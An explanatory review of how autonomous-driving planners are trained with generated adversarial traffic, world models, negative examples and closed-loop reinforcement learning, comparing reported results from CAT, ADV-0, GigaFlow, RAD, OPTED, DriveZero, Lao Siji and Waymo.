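$$\text{score}_i=p_i\sum_{j=1}^{5}q_j\,c_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of path $i$ according to the traffic model, and $q_j$ is the probability of the policy's past drive $j$. If the two vehicles would collide at time step $k$, $c_{ij}$ is $0.99^k$, and otherwise it is 0. Suppose there are five past drives, each with $q_j = 0.2$. A path with a probability of 0.3 that hits one of them at step 20 scores 0.049. A path with a probability of 0.1 that hits four of them at step 30 scores 0.059, so CAT picks the second path even though it is less likely.

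The policy then drives through the altered scene and learns from the result by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used 400 scenes from a Waymo dataset for training and 100 for testing.

| Traffic in training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT's attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic | Route completed, CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
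| Hand-written attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

Attacks generated during training worked better than attacks generated in advance. CAT had an advantage in the tests that used its own attacks, but its policy also crashed less often in ordinary recorded traffic.

### Attacks on one planner's weaknesses

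CAT's policy used a simple simulated laser scanner, but many planners need camera images, which take a lot of computation to generate. Rendering one 5.4-second scene for six cameras took about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor in the experiment where 50 hazard scenes roughly halved each planner's collision rate. Each search tried around 60 attacks, and Seyam and colleagues estimated that rendering every attack from every search would take 4,300 processor-hours per planner.

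They avoided this by building a stand-in that plans without images. The planners they tested, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, have a perception part that turns images into numerical features and a planning part that turns those features into a trajectory. The stand-in keeps an exact copy of the planning part. A small network called an adapter replaces perception and calculates the features from the exact positions of road users and lanes. The adapter has 0.83 million adjustable weights, compared with about 90 million in each full planner. It learns by minimising

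$$\lambda_f\lVert A(b)-c\rVert^2+\lambda_t\lVert\hat\pi(b)-\tau\rVert^2$$

Here $b$ describes the scene, $A(b)$ is the adapter's output, and $c$ is what the real planner's perception produced from the images. The stand-in's trajectory is $\hat\pi(b)$, and the real planner's is $\tau$. The weights are $\lambda_f = 1$ and $\lambda_t = 0.1$. Training the stand-in this way is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs.

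The stand-in is differentiable, so software can calculate how a slight change in another car's steering would affect the planned trajectory. The method uses this to create training scenes:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the attacking car's steering and acceleration so that it reaches a point on the ego vehicle's planned path at the same time as the ego vehicle. Further terms keep the attacker on the road, clear of other vehicles and within realistic limits. The stand-in replans as the attack changes.
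2. The program sorts the attacks into a grid of 25 cells by angle of approach and timing, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same one. It then keeps the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle.
3. A geometric solver looks for an escape, the drivable path that stays furthest from the attacker. If no path keeps 4 metres away after a one-second reaction delay, the program discards the scene.
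4. A video generator renders the remaining scenes, and the real planner learns to copy the escapes.

The search took about 30 processor-hours per planner and the rendering another 70. Seyam and colleagues retrained only the planning part, on data in which about 14% of the examples came from generated scenes.

On real recordings, 60% of the collisions the stand-in predicted for SparseDrive and 67% of those it predicted for DiffusionDrive also occurred with the real planner, compared with a base rate of about 1.5%. But the stand-in missed nearly half of the real planners' collisions. In the finished scenes, the original SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 cases and the original DiffusionDrive in 26.

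Training worked better when the scenes targeted the planner being trained. SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP was 12.2% after training on scenes that targeted it and 15.7% after training on scenes that targeted DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive's rates were 19.2% with its own scenes and 30.8% with SparseDrive's. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive were more varied. NeuroNCAP renders its images by a different method from the training scenes, so the planners had not just learned the quirks of one video generator.

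### A language model and a learning opponent

*VILTA* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, as the attacker. A rule picks the nearest vehicle within a danger zone and assigns it a hazardous manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly if it is ahead in the same lane or cutting in if it is in the next lane. Gemini receives a description of the scene from above and edits an ordinary path so that the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre. Software then smooths the path and makes it drivable.

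In challenging traffic in three CARLA towns, the resulting VILTA policy crashed in 34% of trips on average, compared with 57% for CAT and 48% for the VLM-RL baseline. In normal traffic, the rates were 21% for VILTA, 29% for CAT and 25% for VLM-RL. These differences are uncertain because each result comes from only three training runs, which varied widely. CAT also crashed far less often per kilometre than VILTA in normal traffic.

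*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, in which an attacker and a driving policy train against each other. The attacker tries to reduce the policy's whole reward, which covers progress as well as collisions. In scene $X$, the ideal attacker would choose path $Y$ with probability

$$P_{\text{attack}}(Y\mid X)\propto P_{\text{traffic}}(Y\mid X)\,e^{-J(Y)/T}$$

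$P_{\text{traffic}}$ comes from a model of ordinary traffic, $J(Y)$ is the reward the policy would earn against path $Y$, and $T$ controls how strongly the attacker favours harmful paths. If one path is a tenth as likely as another in ordinary traffic but cuts the policy's reward from 50 to 10, the attacker would choose it about five times as often as the other when $T=10$.

ADV-0 approximates this ideal through preference learning. The attacker generates several paths, and a quick calculation estimates the driving policy's reward against each. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce the more harmful path in each pair, while keeping its paths close to those of the traffic model. The policy trains against the updated attacker, and the cycle repeats.

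Averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24.0% of runs, compared with 27.9% for those trained with CAT and 32.0% for those trained on recorded traffic alone. ADV-0's policies also crashed less often than CAT's when tested against CAT's attacks (27.1% compared with 31.3%), so they had learned to handle more than the attacker they trained against.

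### Generating rare objects and scenes

Changing paths can't create an object that was never in the recording. To add one, engineers can use a world model, a learned model that generates what happens next in a scene, given the car's actions. In February 2026, Waymo introduced one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos (Waymo, 2026). Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera images and laser scans.

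Engineers control the Waymo World Model by specifying how the car drives, by setting the layout of the road and its traffic, or by describing the scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Neural reconstructions break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, but Waymo reports that its model stays realistic because it can generate the missing views. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

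Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, did measure a benefit for one rare object, a truck carrying large trees. Branches almost completely hide such a truck when it is seen from behind. The team, led from the Chinese company Meituan, had found fewer than five clips of these trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They adapted their world model by training a small set of additional weights on an equal mixture of these clips and ordinary driving. The model could then place the truck in new scenes, given a box marking its position, a picture and a description.

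Adding 500 generated clips to 50,000 real ones raised the share of these trucks that a detector found from 1.0% to 69.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%. The test contained only 99 labelled boxes, which may show only a few different trucks. Cheng and colleagues also tested only detection, and planners often hit vehicles that they have detected.

### Learning from bad trajectories

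Another approach leaves the traffic unchanged and trains the policy on an unsafe trajectory that is labelled as unsafe. Engineers choose the specific mistakes in advance, whereas ChauffeurNet's penalties apply to whatever trajectory the network plans.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, selected mistakes that closely resemble good driving. From a library of about 16,000 trajectories, they took those between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human's path on average that scored zero on NAVSIM v2's safety and driving-quality measure. About 86% of training scenes had at least one. Their method, NegWAM, adds a penalty for each bad trajectory:

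$$\max(0,\ 0.9a-d)$$

Here $a$ is the bad trajectory's average distance from the human path, and $d$ is its distance from the planned one. If the bad trajectory is 0.8 metres from the human path and 0.5 metres from the plan, the penalty is 0.22. A plan that matches the human path has no penalty. A second training task teaches the network to rate the human trajectory above the bad ones, given the camera image.

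On NAVSIM v2's difficult scenes, the score rose from 37.7 to 40.4 out of 100. The same amount of extra training without bad examples raised it to 38.2. In the detailed scores, the improvement came mainly from staying on the road. In the original scenes, the score for staying on the road rose from 88.7 to 94.4, while the one for avoiding collisions fell from 96.8 to 96.6.

In closed-loop tests in HUGSIM, the overall HD-Score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but the gain came entirely from easy scenes. In the most extreme scenes, the score fell from 12.6 to 10.8. Learning to avoid bad trajectories in recorded scenes therefore did not prepare the planner for the hardest traffic.

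In *SafeAlign-VLA*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for bad examples in recorded driving. They labelled a trajectory unsafe if the car came within two seconds of a collision, assuming everyone kept their speed and direction. This broad definition covered about a third of NAVSIM's training scenes. For each unsafe trajectory, software tried other speeds along the same lane and kept the best-scoring result as the correction.

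The model first learned to turn the unsafe trajectory into the corrected one, guided by a written analysis of the mistake. Reinforcement learning then rewarded trajectories near the correction and penalised those near the mistake. The NAVSIM score rose from 87.8 to 89.1. But the same score was used to select the corrections and formed part of the reward, so some of the gain may come from fitting the test. On DeepAccident, a set of simulated accidents, 3.36% of the model's plans led to a collision, compared with 5.13% for the best of five other models.

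### Realistic and avoidable hazards

A physically possible path can still be an implausible way to drive. CAT's attacker follows a fixed path for eight seconds and doesn't brake when a collision is imminent, although most drivers would. CAT and ADV-0 reduce this problem by starting from a model of ordinary traffic, but that model doesn't show how often real drivers behave like the attacker.

Tests on real hazards provide better evidence. ADV-0 searched recordings for dangerous or unusual scenes, such as those in which vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. When the surrounding traffic could react, ADV-0's policies had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for policies trained on recorded traffic alone. This suggests that training on artificial attacks helps policies handle real hazards, although the policies still drove in simulation.

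Avoidability matters because a policy can't learn a good response to a crash that no response would prevent. Seyam and colleagues discarded 15% of their attacks as unavoidable. But their solver was given the attacker's entire future path, which a driver has to guess, and the one-second delay makes up for only part of that advantage. ADV-0's attacker can also be too strong. The policy learned less when the attacker almost always chose the most harmful path than when the attacker was more varied.

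### Timid driving

A car that drives as if every nearby vehicle will cut in may become too cautious to be useful. In CAT's comparison, training with hand-written attacks reduced crashes in recorded traffic but also lowered route completion from 72.9% to 62.4%. The policy trained with CAT completed 72.5% of its route, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more realistic attacks. Policies trained with ADV-0 completed 74.2%, compared with 69.2% for those trained only on recorded traffic.

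Some hesitation may not show up in these figures, because a car also gets further when it crashes less. In normal traffic, VILTA's policy completed more of its route than VLM-RL's but drove about 5% slower. SafeAlign-VLA's progress score fell from 81.1 to 80.4 when Tian and colleagues first introduced unsafe examples. It rose to 81.7 after reinforcement learning, which included a reward for getting as far as the corrected trajectory.

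Seyam and colleagues found little change in ordinary driving, but they measured it in open loop, so they couldn't tell whether a car would hesitate at every junction. Waymo's world model could help engineers check for such hesitation, because they can replay a situation in which the car gave way and test in simulation whether it could safely have gone first.

### Hazards that nobody imagined

Automatic search can find dangers that its designers didn't list. Seyam and colleagues' search found six types of attack, none of which they had specified. ADV-0's attacker found ways to make a car stall at a junction without a collision. VILTA, by contrast, chooses from a fixed list of manoeuvres.

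But people still decide what a search can change. Seyam and colleagues' scenes contain one attacking car and no attacking pedestrians or cyclists, and CAT's attackers are also vehicles, so neither search could make a child run into the road or a cyclist fall. World models allow a much wider range of hazards, but someone has to request a hazard such as an elephant, and Cheng and colleagues generated trucks carrying trees because they already knew about them. Dashcam footage can supply events that no engineer thought of, if someone filmed them.

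A policy may not need to train on every hazard if what it learns from some carries over to others. ADV-0's results against unfamiliar attackers support this idea, but DiffusionDrive gained only about a third as much from SparseDrive's scenes as from its own. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves a lower bound on a policy's reward in real traffic, based on its reward against the attacker. The proof assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, so it does not cover events far outside that model.

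## Training on the planner's own driving in simulation

Many of the policies that learned from generated hazards did so by driving in a simulator, which can also teach a policy to deal with its own mistakes. ChauffeurNet's engineers had to guess which mistakes their network would make and alter recorded paths to include them. When a policy drives during training, engineers can train it on the situations its actual mistakes lead to.

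No human drove from those positions, so the training signal must come from elsewhere. If the policy has drifted 60 cm to the right and a parked van is 30 metres ahead, a teacher can supply the path the car should take from there, as in DAgger, and the policy copies it. Alternatively, the simulator can let the car continue and penalise it if it hits the van. This is reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require anyone to know the right path in advance. But the penalty doesn't show whether the car should have steered or braked, or which of its last 20 decisions was wrong, so reinforcement learning needs far more driving than copying a teacher does.

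### A reward on top of imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined a reward with ordinary behaviour cloning. The team, mostly at Waymo, trained a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The sum adds up the reward $R$ that the policy collects in simulation, with later rewards counting for less because $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The logarithm is high when the policy gives a high probability to the human actions in the recordings $\mathcal{D}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms guide the policy in common situations, but it has to rely mainly on the reward in a position that no recording covers.

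The reward is very simple:

$$R=\min(d_{\text{car}}-1,\ 0)+\text{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\,-2,\,0)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car 40 cm from another vehicle and 70 cm inside the road edge receives −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9, and a car more than a metre from both receives 0. Lu and colleagues left speed, comfort and traffic rules to the imitation term.

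The researchers had over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. To find difficult segments, they trained a classifier to predict whether an existing planner would crash or nearly crash in a simulated rerun. They grouped the test scenes by the classifier's score. The table shows the percentage of runs in which planners trained on the hardest tenth of the data hit something or left the road.

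| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Progress compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than adversarial imitation and 55% fewer than plain behaviour cloning. Adversarial imitation also trains in closed loop, so the 38% reduction mainly reflects the benefit of the reward.

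Across all scenes, however, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often than the combined policy, although the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered less of its route, which gave it fewer chances to crash. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without many more failures.

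They sorted 40 failures of each policy by cause. The reward had helped most with clipping something at the side, which fell from 16 cases to 8, and with leaving the road, which fell from 8 to 2. But seven of the combined policy's crashes, and none of adversarial imitation's, followed a bad merge or a move into the wrong lane, which the reward did not penalise.

### GigaFlow: driving without human examples

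Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used no recordings. In GigaFlow, a simulator they built at Apple, a single policy controls every car, lorry, bicycle and pedestrian. This is self-play, the method programs have used to learn Go by playing against themselves. Other road users react to the car because the same policy controls them, and they improve as the policy does.

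Each road user has to reach random destinations. It earns rewards for arriving and for keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The weights of these rewards and penalties vary at random between road users, and each one receives only its own weights. Some therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic, so the policy has to cope with neighbours whose habits it can't observe.

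One training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. It cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km. The simulator can run this fast because the policy has only six million weights and receives positions and speeds instead of images.

Most of those kilometres were as uneventful as human driving, so the training algorithm discarded decisions that turned out about as well as a second network had predicted, up to 80% of those recorded. This concentrated training on rare moments without anyone having to list them. Some skills still took a long time to appear. In a test where an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one, every car got through reliably only after about 90 million km of training.

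The policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reacting traffic, compared with 92 for the rule-based PDM-Closed, though it had never trained on nuPlan's streets. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and attributed them all to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users.

In GigaFlow itself, the policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. For this test, the researchers reduced the simulated noise and set every road user to put safety first. The figure therefore measures how safely careful copies of one policy drive around each other and can't be compared with human crash rates.

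### RAD: rewards for a policy that uses cameras

A policy that uses cameras can't practise at GigaFlow's scale, because the simulator has to render every image. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead took 2,000 hours of human driving and selected 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They made a neural reconstruction of each clip, trained on 3,968 and kept 337 for testing.

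The network trained first on perception, then on imitation, and finally on a mixture of four reinforcement-learning steps to each imitation step. It received a penalty for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path or pointing too far from that path's direction. Any of these ended the run, since the rendered images become unreliable afterwards.

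RAD crashed in 8.9% of the test scenes, compared with 27.0% for the best of three planners trained by imitation. Those planners also differ from RAD in design, so a fairer comparison is with a version of RAD that Gao and colleagues trained only by imitation in the final stage. It crashed in 22.9% of scenes. A version trained only by reinforcement learning in that stage crashed in 14.3% and drove further from the human path.

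The penalties alone were too sparse to help much. Training on them with a standard learning algorithm gave a crash rate of 24.9%, no better than imitation. Gao and colleagues therefore added direct hints. If the car was about to hit something ahead, training shifted probability from accelerating to braking, and if a fixed obstacle was on the left, it shifted probability towards steering right. The hints without the standard algorithm gave a crash rate of 18.7%, and the two together gave 8.9%. RAD's success thus depends partly on simple rules about which direction the car should have moved.

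### OPTED: trial and error without images

Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, divided the work between two simulators so that the expensive one is used sparingly:

1. A teacher network learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator without images, where it receives exact positions and a map. Its reward covers progress along the route, collisions and leaving the road.
2. A camera-based policy, already trained by imitation, drives in AlpaSim, with rendered images.
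3. Software copies each situation the policy reaches into the teacher's simulator, and the teacher drives on from there.
4. The camera-based policy learns to plan the path the teacher took. It then drives again, and the process returns to step 3.

The team tested this on two published models, LTFv6 and VaVAM, and compared it with part of another method, RoaD, short for "rollouts as demonstrations". According to Da Col and colleagues, the policy in RoaD proposes several plans at each step, the simulated car follows the one closest to the recorded human path, and the resulting drive becomes a new demonstration. LTFv6 and VaVAM produce only one plan at a time, so the team could use only RoaD's recovery mode, which steers the car back to the human path when the plan departs from it by more than 3 metres. The table gives AlpaSim scores out of 100 on 441 scenes.

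| Training | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Imitation of recordings, with rendered images | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| RoaD's recovery mode | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 37.1 |

Imitation alone raised VaVAM's score to 25.2, so most of its improvement came from adapting to the rendered images and new scenes. Imitation halved LTFv6's score, even though it reduced the average distance from the human path from 4.34 to 0.60 metres. The comparison suggests that a human path becomes a poorer guide the further the car is from it, because the human never had to drive from the car's position, though it is not a fair test of RoaD as a whole.

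In a separate experiment without images, OPTED reached 95% of its teacher's score after 6,800 runs, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. AlpaSim took 524 seconds to collect 32 scenes on eight GPUs. At that speed, 6,800 scenes would take about 31 hours and 6.2 million more than three years.

A teacher that drives better does not always produce a better student. In the experiment without images, one teacher with a memory averaged 3.74 km between infractions, but its student averaged 2.08 km. A teacher without memory averaged 3.17 km and its student 2.86 km. The first student couldn't reproduce decisions that depended on earlier events, and a teacher placed in the middle of someone else's drive has no memory of the earlier part. OPTED's students also scored far below their teacher's 64.8 in AlpaSim.

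### DriveZero: a student that never practises

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, uses no rendering. Its teacher, DriveRL, learned from its own driving rather than by copying humans, using reinforcement learning in simulated traffic based on nuPlan recordings. This took 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. The camera-based student then trained on recorded images rather than its own driving, and its labels were the paths DriveRL would have taken instead of the human drivers' paths.

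The teacher's paths were no better to copy than human ones. On NAVSIM, a small version of the student scored 93.9 when trained on human paths and 93.6 when trained on DriveRL's. Adding DriveRL's paths to several different destinations from the same recorded moment raised the score to 94.4. A recording can't supply these extra paths because the human took only one route.

The full student scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 after further training on simulated scenes from SimScale. In HUGSIM, where it had to deal with the results of its own plans, the additional scenes raised its score from 39.4 to 46.6, compared with a previous best of 38.5. Closed-loop driving can therefore improve without practice in a rendered simulator, although nobody has tested whether such practice would also help this student.

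### comma.ai: a teacher that knows where the car must end up

Because comma.ai's policies had learned to exploit the distortions in shifted camera views, Goff and colleagues also built a world model. It generates each new image from the previous two seconds of video, the car's new position and one second of the original recording from later in the drive.

Giving the model a glimpse of the future also makes it possible to label the policy's mistakes. The model is trained to continue the drive and arrive where the human arrived, so it plans a path there from the simulated car's current position. If the policy has drifted half a metre to the left, the path leads back to the middle of the lane, where the human ended up. Without the glimpse, the model had no tendency to recover from a bad position. The model acts as a teacher for the policy, which learns to produce the same steering and acceleration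 without receiving the future itself.

The engineers trained the world model on up to 400,000 minutes of driving. To prepare the policy for a real car, they also simulated delayed steering, wind and differences between vehicles. One flaw in the world model was that its generated images showed too small a shift when the engineers forced the car half a metre to one side.

### Lao Siji: testing the parts separately

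Most of these methods change several things at once. *Lao Siji* is especially informative because the team, at Southeast University in Nanjing, removed the parts one at a time. It started from comma.ai's openpilot model, which already keeps its lane and follows the car ahead. The team froze the part that interprets images and trained about 5% of the weights, including a small added network for the route and the car's motion. The training data had four main sources:

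- **Human recordings:** about 103,000 frames, labelled with the path the driver took.
- **Perturbed recordings:** 70,000 of those frames from a position up to a metre to the side or a few degrees off course, with the driver's path still as the label.
- **Corrected rollouts:** 273,000 situations that earlier versions of the policy reached in AlpaSim, with a path back to the route.
- **Uncorrected rollouts:** 41,000 further situations with no path to copy, only a penalty for planning to pass too close to something.

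The teacher for the corrected rollouts is a formula. It takes the centre line of the route and shifts it by up to 50 cm to match the human driver's position in the lane. It then draws a smooth curve from the car to that line, taking 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, whichever is the shortest time that keeps sideways acceleration below 4 metres per second squared. The formula never slows the car down, and it provides no correction if the car is more than 5 metres away or the curve would pass too close to an obstacle.

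The clearance penalty is $\max(0,\ 0.3-d)$, where $d$ is the gap in metres between the planned car and the nearest road edge or road user. A gap of 10 cm gives a penalty of 0.2. The penalty can move the plan sideways but can't shorten it, so the policy can't avoid the penalty by stopping.

After the network makes its plan, a hand-written program sets the speed to the lowest of the network's planned speed, a safe speed for the bend, and a limit based on the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead.

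On 433 AlpaSim scenes, the average score rose from 0.377 for the original openpilot model to 0.907, where 1 is perfect. Human and perturbed recordings, together with the new route input, raised it to 0.766 before any closed-loop training, which was more than two thirds of the total gain. Five rounds of rollouts then added 0.142, mostly in the first two. The rollouts added more, 0.319, when the network's plan bypassed the hand-written program and went straight to the simulator's controller, so the program had been compensating for some of the policy's mistakes.

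| Change to the final system | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| No corrected rollouts | −0.117 |
| No perturbed recordings | −0.063 |
| No memory of the route | −0.042 |
| No uncorrected rollouts | −0.008 |
| No clearance penalty on uncorrected rollouts | −0.007 |
| No speed limit based on the vehicle ahead | −0.150 |
| Plan sent straight to the controller | −0.122 |

The two smallest effects could be due to chance. The clearance penalty may still help, because the corrected rollouts carried a similar penalty throughout. In an earlier version without a teacher, adding the uncorrected rollouts with their penalty raised the score by 0.111. Perturbed recordings remained useful even alongside real mistakes, perhaps because they cover positions around every recorded one, while rollouts cover only the errors that earlier policies made.

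Rollout training reduced the scenes in which the car left the road or its route from 56 to 16. Collisions with vehicles ahead stayed at about 15 scenes whatever the team changed in training, but rose to 76 when the team removed the speed limit based on the vehicle ahead. The corrections taught the policy to steer back to its route, but avoiding these collisions still depended on the original model's estimate and a hand-written rule. The teacher's corrections never included slowing down, so the experiment can't show whether a policy could learn to brake this way.

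Adding direct imitation of the human drivers in the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Longer training on recordings brought the planner's path closest to the human one but added the most collisions and road departures.

The team then ran the system on other tests without further training.

| System | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 | not given |
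| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.2 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 90.1 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| openpilot | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 80.5 |
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.7 |

Only Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained in AlpaSim. The team cautions that the low AlpaSim scores of UniAD, AutoVLA, DrivoR and WA-JEPA reflect the unfamiliar rendered images as much as the planners' quality. The HUGSIM results support this, because Lao Siji's lead over WA-JEPA disappears there. Odyssey was not entirely new to Lao Siji, since 68 of its 100 routes share recordings with the training data, while py123d_garage received points from the recorded route. The team had also used the 433 AlpaSim scenes to choose its final design, but Lao Siji came third in the AlpaSim challenge, which used separate scenes.

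The whole process took about 36 hours on one graphics processor, compared with roughly 2,000 for DriveZero's teacher.

### Rewards that leave something out

A policy that learns from rewards may find a way to earn them that its designers didn't intend. *DriveZero*'s best student scored higher than a human driver on NAVSIM, but that result depends heavily on the scoring. The human had perfect marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe distance, while the student scored 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. The student came out ahead only because it made more progress. Training also taught part of the network to predict the components of this score.

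Other rewards have led to more obvious failures. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies, trained by self-play for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, that exploited the reward at stop lines at traffic lights and disregarded stop signs. In OPTED, an early teacher earned a positive reward only if it reached its goal in time, so it learned to drive fast and jerkily. Da Col and colleagues replaced this with a reward for each stretch of the route completed in the correct lane.

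Xiaomi's team made it harder for the planner to trade one fault for another. DriveRL receives six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, rule-following and comfort, and its reward depends on their product. If one score is 0 and the other five are 1, the product is 0, whereas the average would be 0.83. But this method penalises only the faults that the scores measure. AlpaSim's scoring ignores traffic lights, so Lao Siji's score of 0.907 is not evidence that it stops at red lights.

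### Traffic that doesn't react

In the Waymo experiment, in 15 of the combined policy's 40 failures, a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car had departed from the recording. Adversarial imitation had 6 such failures. Training on these collisions can teach a policy to keep to the recorded timing instead of driving well. RAD and Lao Siji also trained with replayed traffic. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which corrects a camera-based policy in CARLA, assumes that nobody reacts to the car over short periods.

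Lao Siji tested making the car stop exactly where the human driver had, and for as long, but this didn't improve the score. If the car then pulled away slightly late, the recorded vehicle behind drove into it.

In self-play, traffic reacts to the planner, but copies of one policy may be easier to drive among than people. The Tartu policies relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested planners during 100 billion steps of self-play and found that more training alone did not close the gap between driving among copies and driving among rule-based cars. The paper describes GigaFlow's random mixture of driving styles as a convincing solution. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for behaving as a model of human traffic would, because policies that only maximise a reward may be hard for people to predict.

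### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can also be wrong about the car itself. On motorways, VaVAM sometimes planned to go much slower than its current speed, which required impossible braking, and AlpaSim's standard controller responded by making the car swerve. After Da Col and colleagues limited the combined braking and sideways acceleration, the OPTED version's score rose from 37.1 to 50.6 without further training. That gain is more than twice the difference between OPTED and RoaD's recovery mode on the same model.

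Gao and colleagues list weaknesses in rendering pedestrians, low light and views that the recording car never had. A policy needs all three to learn how to respond to a child stepping out at dusk. OPTED and Lao Siji froze the networks that interpret images while training in simulation. OPTED did this partly to stop those networks from adapting to flaws in the rendering. Freezing them also meant that practice in the simulator could not improve how they recognise hazards.

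Two of these projects have put their policies in real cars. comma.ai's driver-assistance system, which a person supervises, uses policies trained in both of the company's simulators. Xiaomi drove a small fleet in real traffic with a version of DriveRL trained by self-play, which received objects and a map from the car's perception system. The camera-based student that set the records on NAVSIM and HUGSIM did not drive these cars. As evidence, Xiaomi presents a demonstration on a crowded city street, but it does not report the distance driven or the number of interventions. PlusAI (2026) also uses self-play to train SuperDrive, its software for self-driving trucks, and a separate safety layer checks the plans.

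The measured improvements all come from simulation: the 38% fewer failures in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, RAD's lower crash rate, GigaFlow's 17.5 years between incidents, and the higher scores of OPTED, DriveZero and Lao Siji. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they can make no claims about the physical world until someone transfers such a policy to it. Counting interventions by road-testing the same car on the same routes before and after closed-loop training would show how much of the improvement carries over to real driving.

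## Learned drivers on public roads and the checks around them

Learned systems already drive passengers on public roads, so some evidence comes from real streets as well as from simulators. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises, and also runs a robotaxi service much smaller than Waymo's. The London company Wayve licenses its software to carmakers, and in September 2026 Uber began offering rides in London in cars that use it.

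### What the companies have disclosed

In 2018 Waymo did not think ChauffeurNet was ready to replace its own planner. By late 2025 it had rebuilt its system around learned networks, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The post describes three connected parts:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, laser and radar data. It produces a list of objects, along with numerical descriptions of the scene whose content training determines.
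- The driving VLM is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. It interprets unusual scenes from camera images.
- The world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate trajectories for the car.

Training adjusts the weights of all three parts to reduce errors in the decoder's output, so the system is end-to-end in the broad sense. It also keeps explicit representations of objects and road structure, which engineers can inspect. These networks are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. A separate validation layer checks the resulting trajectories before the car follows them. Waymo's post does not give the size of the networks, the exact rules of the validation layer or how often it rejects a plan.

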